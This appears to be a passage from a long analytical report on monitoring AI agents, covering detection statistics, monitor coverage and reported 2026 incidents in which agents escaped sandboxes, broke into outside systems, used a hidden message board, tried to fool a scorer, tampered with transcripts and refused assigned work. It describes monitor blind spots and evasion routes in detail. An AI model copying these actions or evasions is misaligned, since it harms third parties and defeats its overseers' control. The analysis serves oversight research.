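Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about one transcript. An automatic process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began telling the process to delete a folder of access keys and ignore the developer's rules. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion. One reader thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. Someone, apparently the researcher, replied that deleting the keys wouldn't have stopped them, and that the text looked like something the model was repeating from its training data. The reader then described a set-up in which deleting the keys would have worked. The transcript was consistent with both explanations, as was the log of the backup repair.

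Another reader asked why OpenAI used its latest model to monitor that same model, since a scheming model could choose not to report itself. The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it, but said that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory. The researcher still favored relying mainly on the strongest models, partly because most of the misalignment OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it.

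That argument is partly circular, because OpenAI's main evidence about which kinds of misalignment are common comes from its monitors. If a monitor deliberately didn't report scheming by a copy of itself, that evidence would leave the scheming out. Using older models as monitors would address this better, as long as they don't share the newer model's goals. One commenter warned against using small, cheap models, since developers often train them on the outputs of large ones and they might inherit the same faults.

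OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence of recall. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor had flagged them all, its recall for cases of that sort would be at least 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With 30 cases, the lower limit would be 90 per cent. But these limits apply only to misbehaviour that a programmer noticed during normal work. A reader of the post called such reports a low bar and wanted to know how the monitor did against attacks designed to evade it.

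The researcher replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitors should notice it planning one, because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control their reasoning. Red-teaming the monitor was still a high priority. The argument about control weakened within six months, because GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning much better than the earlier models.

In OpenAI's one test with known cases of sabotage, an agent tried to sabotage code changes across a set of tasks, and the latest monitor caught every case. OpenAI said the test was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects. It also said it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in open-ended traffic.

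### Ten cases in ten million runs

As real cases become rarer, a monitor's precision falls. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that are real cases, $r$ the monitor's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, its precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that a company has 10 million runs and a monitor with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The table compares a search for ordinary faults with a search for sabotage:

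| | Faults in 5% of runs | Ten sabotaged runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases | 500,000 | 10 |
| Real cases flagged | 450,000 | 9 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 95,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 83% | 0.009% |

This monitor would be very useful to a developer looking for faults, but someone looking for sabotage would have to open about 11,000 flagged runs for each real case. At five minutes a run, reading all of the roughly 100,000 flagged runs would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for four people. A large AI company could afford to hire four reviewers, but it is doubtful that they would still be attentive when they reached a real case, or that five minutes would be enough to recognise it.

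To make one alert in ten real, the company would need to cut the false alarms from about 100,000 to 81. Solving the formula for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{\pi r (1-P)}{(1-\pi) P}$$

which is about 8 in a million when $P$ is 0.1. Better recall hardly helps. Even a monitor that caught all ten cases could have a false-positive rate of only 9 in a million.

Computer security specialists met this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Only 20 records in a million are then evidence of an intrusion. The table gives the share of alarms that would be real:

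| Share of intrusive records detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limited how useful a detection system could be. He doubted that existing systems could get their false alarm rate down to one in 100,000 and still detect most attacks. He also guessed that if most alarms are false, a security officer will soon learn to ignore all of them, even when there are few enough to investigate.

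OpenAI's monitor had a far lower false-alarm rate than the one in the invented example. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in at least 20 million trajectories, so even if every alert had been false, the rate would have been no more than 50 in a million. Reviewers could read all of those conversations. But a developer can always reduce false alarms by making the monitor stricter about what it flags, and Axelsson notes that detection and false-alarm rates are linked, so this usually lowers recall. The small number of alerts therefore may or may not mean that the agents rarely misbehaved.

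### What a count of zero can establish

If a share $\pi$ of runs are sabotage and the monitor flags each one with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no real case in $N$ runs is

$$(1-\pi r)^N \approx e^{-\pi r N}$$

This falls to 5 per cent when $\pi r N$ is about 3. A company that finds nothing can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below

$$\pi_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{N r}$$

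For 10 million runs, the limits are:

| Recall for sabotage | Upper limit on the rate | Expected cases at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.33 in a million | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 1% | 30 in a million | 300 |
| Unknown | no limit | no limit |

The last column is $3/r$, so it doesn't depend on the number of runs. A company that monitors ten times as many runs and still finds nothing can lower its limit on the rate tenfold, but its limit on the number of cases stays the same. If one sabotaged run can do serious damage, the number of cases matters more than the rate, and the company can lower its limit on that number only by improving recall.

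The formula also requires the monitor's recall for sabotage. OpenAI's recall figures for employee reports and planted code changes can't be used for this, because an agent that knew the monitor's weaknesses could push recall far below either figure. OpenAI's count of zero is still evidence that its agents didn't often write out plans to harm the company, since a monitor that read their reasoning would almost certainly have flagged some of those plans. The count could also have been zero if an agent schemed rarely or didn't write about it.

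A count of flags can also be zero because flags weren't being recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, though it concerned misuse by people rather than misalignment. About 50,000 outside workers had access to Anthropic's models through human-feedback platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use stopped the filters from blocking dangerous exchanges on those platforms and also turned off the recording of flagged exchanges. A dashboard of flags from those platforms would have been empty for those eleven months, regardless of what the workers typed.

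### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's published results resemble OpenAI's. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives upper limits on how often its monitors found each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
| --- | --- |
| Getting round a restriction | below 0.01% |
| Giving a subagent wider permissions | below 0.01% |
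| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised data transfer | below 0.0002% |
| Sandbagging, overt malice or long-term strategic deception | none found |

A completion is a single model response, and a long run contains many. If each run had 100 completions, a rate of 0.01 per cent of completions could mean that the agent got round a restriction in up to one run in 100. These rates therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's count of conversations.

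Before Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview as an agent, several teams spent 24 hours testing its alignment. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, the tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only in later, monitored use inside the company.

Anthropic's monitors cover only part of its internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, lists the coverage of each stream: all completions with extended thinking from common agent scaffolds, 25 per cent of "impactful" tool calls from common coding scaffolds, and 5 per cent of another group of completions that involve tools.

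The effect of this sampling depends on how the harm is spread over the run. If an agent makes 20 harmful tool calls and the monitor has a 25 per cent chance of reading each one, it will read at least one of them 99.7 per cent of the time. If a single edit does all the harm, as in the backup script, the monitor will read it only 25 per cent of the time, so its recall for such edits can't be higher than that, however good its judgement.

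Anthropic has tested part of this system against deliberate attack. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company corrected the report to say that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. A good result for one component is hard to turn into a recall figure for the full process, because a case can still be missed in sampling or review.

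Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss problems that software has flagged. Anthropic runs automated checks for training environments (the tasks on which it trains its models) that reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its system could vet them. Axelsson had predicted this sort of problem among security officers, although Anthropic doesn't say whether its reviewers had grown used to false alarms or simply misjudged the cases.

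The same post describes a success from February 2026, when Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. A model that was hiding its reward hacking would presumably not have left the notes.

### How the 2026 breaches came to light

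On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest happened in April.

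The models had been solving capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a practice machine to find hidden text. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercises had noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either.

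Evidence of the April breach had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months, and a deliberate search found it in a day. Nobody had selected those runs for a close look. Anthropic had built up its monitoring of internal coding agents, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. It acknowledged in a later post, "What this work missed was evaluations."

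The first search also missed a case. It used an agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked one set. Anthropic came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. It contained a fourth breach, committed in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 92,000 transcripts to read.

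The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful but small check on it. That result is consistent with a recall as low as 47 per cent, and Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The first scan also required signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that did harm without leaving its sandbox.

OpenAI found another breach in a similar way. On 18 June, one of its internal agents was researching medical spending and got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents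 tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August.

OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach on 10 September by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read the email the following afternoon. The email came 84 days after the breach. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government hadn't detected the breach on its own, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), its inquiry would also cover why.

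| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | What led to the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | 24 July | Search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Services Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | Review after the Hugging Face intrusion |

In every row, people found the breach by going back through stored records after learning from a different incident what to look for. The monitoring meant to pick out dangerous runs had not caught it, and without the records they would probably have found nothing.

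The monitors at both companies mainly covered other activity. OpenAI's March figure of 99.9 per cent coverage applies only to its internal coding runs, which numbered in the tens of millions. The agent that entered the portal was among the "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that OpenAI later reviewed. The two counts may refer to different periods, but the coding runs appear to have been less than a twentieth as numerous as the runs in the later review.

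Smaller failures also went unnoticed for a while. The investor service Webull reported that Claude agents at Anthropic refused to do parts of an assigned task, and nobody realised until a manual review three days later.

Only one of the breaches drew a quick response from outside. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it. PyPI's systems look for malicious uploads regardless of who sends them, so they could catch the package without identifying that an AI agent was responsible or why it had acted. For the same reason, the removal didn't alert Anthropic that one of its models had uploaded the package.

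### A second reading of the logs

Anthropic first described the July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its main evidence was the models' chain of thought, which often referred to the internet as a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

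The company had by then rerun the models from points inside the transcripts, with some of the evidence changed, much as an investigator could rerun the backup repair with a different comment in the script. For Opus 4.7, it measured how often the model went on to act against the real company's system:

| Change to the transcript | Share of reruns with action against the target |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69% |
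| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more evidence made little difference. It seems to have assumed that it had permission. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the system was real barely changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to take them for real.

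Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and considers both to be misalignment. It found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, which makes the incidents more like reward hacking than sabotage. Anthropic needed a known case, the full transcript and the ability to rerun the model to reach this conclusion, which it could not have drawn from the number of flags alone.

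### Trying the monitors on known breaches

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three July incidents. The offline monitor, which reads stored transcripts, is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage but should also catch unusually reckless behaviour. Auto mode, a Claude Code feature, checks an agent's actions before they run.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
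| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | Probably missed, about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, about 50% flagged | Caught |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning | About 50% flagged | – | No flags |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |

The offline monitor judged Mythos 5's actions harmless because Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation. This supports one explanation for why GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations in the UK AI Security Institute's study when it could read the agent's reasoning. But a developer can't just remove the reasoning, because it can also reveal harm. The research model eventually wrote about the harm it had done by attacking a real system, and without those remarks the monitor flagged nothing.

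Running the offline monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, would have caught all three incidents. This is encouraging, but three cases are very few, and Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either pass on its ordinary traffic.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for attacks, flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript and would have ended all three runs. Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations because they would also have ended the exercises that went as planned, since a capture-the-flag task is itself an instruction to attack something.

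Since July, Anthropic has built monitors that block an agent when it tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic designed them after seeing that behaviour.

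## Which warnings came before the Hugging Face intrusion?

A monitor designed after an incident will usually catch that incident. The signals OpenAI received before its agents broke into Hugging Face are a harder test of ordinary monitoring, because nobody knew at the time what to look for.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

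METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

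### The signals in order

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the attack ended on 13 July. The first three rows of this table come before the intrusion and the last two come after it.

| Date | Signal | How people read it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say | None reported |
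| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, which is a search for reachable network services | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and a monitoring system raised an alert | Someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Staff rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
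| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI's own data might be affected | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Agents in an ExploitGym run were behaving unexpectedly | Staff began stopping the runs that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The message board grew out of training tasks that the agents could not complete. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory credentials, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw. The internal team noticed about two weeks after the first note.

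Also on 26 May, agents in a separate training run found other people's Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and used them to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But anyone reading those runs could have learned, more than six weeks before the intrusion, that OpenAI's agents would use credentials they had no right to.

The alert of 27 June came a day after agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The responders traced it to the right evaluation and identified the message board, so the security tool had worked. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the run continue. Network traffic that looked like an attack may have seemed less alarming because ExploitGym asks agents to attack things. James Anderson described a similar problem in 1980 with users who normally log on at any hour. But the message board wasn't part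 of the test and should have looked odd whatever the agents were working on.

The intrusion began two weeks after the advice to carry on. The staff didn't need to be sure that something was wrong to justify pausing the run. If $C$ is the loss from a pause and $L$ is the loss from an intrusion that the pause would prevent, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of such an intrusion is above $C/L$. If the loss from an intrusion would be 100 times the loss from a pause, any chance above 1 per cent is enough.

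Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July, in what OpenAI describes as a separate chain of events from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. It had also come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without this alert. More than eight days passed between the first theft of data and the alert.

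### The outage

Before the intrusion, the only signal that led OpenAI to interrupt the agents was Artifactory's failure on 4 July, a routine reliability problem. By then the agents had held administrator rights for about eight days, and they had kept them after the alert of 27 June.

The agents accidentally caused the outage by sending Artifactory more traffic than it could handle. They had nothing to gain from it, since they needed Artifactory for their messages. The failure exposed misbehaviour that had been going on for weeks, whereas in the backup example a successful run might conceal sabotage.

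A developer can't count on this happening again. The agents set up a new board on 8 July and sent tens of thousands of messages over the next five days, but OpenAI reports no second outage and no alert until 19 July. A small group of agents might never have overloaded the service.

The repair also shows that it is not enough to treat such a case as an ordinary fault. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research workloads, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The rebuilt service went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents reached the public internet through Artifactory again. That afternoon they started a new board, writing the messages in folder names.

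Unlike an ordinary bug fix, this repair might not last, because the agents were looking for a way around it. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, within twelve hours of the rebuild. Anderson had complained that many systems threw away records of failed attempts. OpenAI kept the records of these attempts, but its report doesn't mention anyone acting on them.

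Rebuilding Artifactory also did not change how the agents behaved. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Missing the signals in May delayed the response and let training continue under conditions that probably made the behaviour more likely in July.

### Where the process broke down

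Recording worked fairly well. OpenAI later gave METR about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and METR estimates that these covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board. One weakness was the shared credential, because when many agents log in under the same name, the service's own access records may not show which agent did what.

The largest gap was in where OpenAI used its monitors. It had monitors that could read an agent's reasoning, but had used them mainly on internal coding. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an account of the company's 29 October post, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its misalignment monitors were not active in these evaluations. The remaining tools watched network and account activity or checked whether services were running, and none of them read what the agents wrote about their plans.

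False alarms are a poor excuse for this gap. In the earlier example of ten sabotaged runs in ten million, almost every flag was false because real cases were so rare. In July they were common. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, without giving an exact number. The table shows what a monitor with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would have flagged if 1,200 of them used the board:

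| Agents launched | Board users flagged | Other agents flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24,000 | 1,080 | 228 | 83% |
| 90,000 | 1,080 | 888 | 55% |

Reviewers would have found that at least half of the flags were real cases, but the monitor would have had to check for something outside the task, such as messages between agents. A monitor that checked for hacking in general would also have flagged most of the harmless runs, as Anthropic's cyber classifiers would in the same kind of exercise.

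On 27 June, staff understood what the agents were doing but misjudged how dangerous it was. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, even though its own responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. The leaders therefore dealt with a compromised service without knowing that agents had been using it to work together, and cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July.

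OpenAI's leaders may have been warned about a gap in monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion and failed to fix it. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report of 29 September, which says that two employees emailed executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen messages, but the employees spoke anonymously.

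The response to the 19 July alert was better but still slow. The security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents broke out of the Artifactory container and took control of the machine it ran on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. This matters most for the advice of 27 June, because an unclear rule, missing information and pressure to finish the tests would each need a different remedy, and OpenAI doesn't say which was to blame. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

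California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he alleges that the attack was foreseeable because the company ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. The published chronology supports only part of this claim. It shows that OpenAI had seen agents escape their limits and use the board, but not that staff had noticed agents targeting Hugging Face before July.

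### What the debugging data explained

OpenAI's ordinary performance data helped explain the behaviour afterwards. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent). These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

The difference is even larger for individual tasks. The chance that an unsolved task came up on the board, divided by the chance for one that some model had solved, is

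$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up. A developer deciding which runs to read first could have started with a list of tasks that nobody ever solves. Compiling that list requires no knowledge of hacking or misalignment.

The figure doesn't prove that impossibility alone drove agents to the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, and an agent has reason to work longer on a hard task. That extra time could explain most of the link between unsolved tasks and the board. The cause matters less for choosing which runs to read, because a developer can see both the budget and the task's history in advance.

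Tasks that models had solved may also have contained a warning. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve using the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 had no correct answer on record. If the estimate is right, models produced the flag for at least 71 of the impossible tasks, presumably by another route. The estimate may be too high. But a correct answer to a task that can't be solved as intended is a sign of cheating, and a developer who looked only at failed runs would miss it.

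OpenAI found the same problem in training. When it reviewed the reasoning from past runs, it found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. The scores alone would have made both runs look successful.

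Counting incidents without separating them by severity could also have been misleading. In one of the training runs, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while its more serious forms, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI found all of this in searches it made after July, using better methods and guided by a known incident. The evidence was in the records, but a routine review in May or June might not have found it. Listing the unsolved tasks, however, would have taken very little work.

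### What the agents wanted

OpenAI and METR explain the agents' motive somewhat differently. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that most of the agents were more interested in how the test was scored.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents had already worked out a method of producing the flag (the answer) for any task within four hours. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, some by learning to falsify their tool records. Others hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how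 the scorer worked.

The agents broke into another company because they wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

METR had a language model sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

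| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier records were the main motive for about 30. Most agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ less than they first seem. METR also didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

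Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

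There is little sign of a long-standing plan to harm Hugging Face or OpenAI. The attack grew out of attempts to pass a test, and hundreds of agents joined within hours of one agent finding a way in. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. Some agents did disguise what they were doing. For example, one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, with the immediate aim of getting the change through.

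Reward hacking describes most of this, but some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that does this is no longer just trying to maximise its own score. The group was still trying to pass the test by cheating, and METR found no larger goal behind it.

### Would the new monitor have warned OpenAI in time?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The October post supports this with a test that replayed the recorded activity to OpenAI's current monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

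It is unclear from these times when OpenAI considers the escape to have begun. Thirty hours before the first theft of data was late on 9 July, and that night an agent broke out of its sandbox into the virtual machine around it and then reached the internet. But other agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the theft. If OpenAI counts from the later escape, the agents had almost two days of unauthorised internet access before the alert. If it counts from the earlier one, the alert would have come about three days before the theft, and "more than 30 hours" understates the warning time.

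Either warning would have come early enough to help if staff had reacted as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping the runs within six hours, but not if they had reacted as they did on 27 June. The replay tests whether software raises an alert, so it can't show what people would have done next, although OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for pausing a run.

The replay was also an easy test of detection, because one alert counted as a success and there were many agents to catch. METR found that 53 agents had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message. If a monitor had an independent 5 per cent chance of flagging each of them, it would flag at least one about 93 per cent of the time. The same monitor would miss an agent working alone 95 per cent of the time. The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. METR searched for agents that tried to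 manipulate their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. An agent that wanted to deceive OpenAI's staff would have more reason to keep its plans out of its reasoning.

OpenAI built and improved the monitor after seeing the incident, so it knew which activity the monitor had to catch. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. METR and Redwood Research can't provide one, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned repairs. The press accounts of the post give no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless runs would also have triggered the monitor.

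There is better evidence that OpenAI could have caught the agents with tools it already had. Auto-review, a feature of Codex, has a second model check an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. OpenAI tried it on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Those results are preliminary and also come from OpenAI. But OpenAI designed Auto-review for customers' coding work, so it is less likely than the new monitor to have been tailored to this incident.

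The new monitors have also caught at least one real incident. In September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. This is stronger evidence than a replay because nobody knew the outcome beforehand and people had to act on the alert. But it is only one case, and it involved an agent escaping onto the internet, which OpenAI had spent the summer learning to detect.

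## Can the record be trusted when the agent can reach it?

OpenAI and METR reconstructed the July intrusion from computer records made while the agents were running. Some of the agents had been trying to change those records. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data wrote that they were interested in tampering with their own transcripts.

A developer who is debugging can usually assume that the log is true and mostly complete. Software sometimes loses entries, for example when a server is overloaded, but it loses them regardless of what they contain. If 1 per cent of entries are lost at random, the entry for any particular step has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. An agent that could choose which entries to delete would need to delete only one to hide what it did. In the backup run, that entry would be the edit at step 3. Without it, a reader couldn't tell which folders the new script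 copies.

An investigator who suspects sabotage has to ask whether the log is complete, whether the agent could have influenced what went into it, and whether anyone could have changed it afterwards.

### Completeness

A log is complete if every action leaves an entry. Developers usually record an agent's actions in the scaffold, but a log made there can miss what a script does after a tool call starts it. The script may keep running after the call returns. In one case METR examined, an agent started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

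Numbered entries make some losses visible. If a log jumps from entry 41 to entry 43, a reader knows that 42 is missing. Numbering doesn't help with an action that never received a number, so an investigator also needs a second record of the same events. If the second record lists $n$ events that the log should contain, and the investigator finds $m$ of them there, the estimated completeness of the log is

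$$\hat{c} = \frac{m}{n}$$

To check how complete its transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. It found the exact action for 93 messages, only the responsible agent for six more, and nothing for the last one. METR relied mainly on this result to estimate that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 per cent. Some activity was missing because an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, had reset and erased its recent history. Other transcripts stopped too early.

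The estimate covers only actions that leave a trace in the second record, so it includes messages posted to the board but not files an agent read in its own sandbox. It will be too high if the same events tend to be missing from both records, as they would be if an agent deleted a message and erased the matching part of its transcript.

METR saw agents try to delete messages but found none that succeeded, and it thinks the board's contents were probably intact. It can't be sure, because agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR had no transcripts from those last days.

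### Independence

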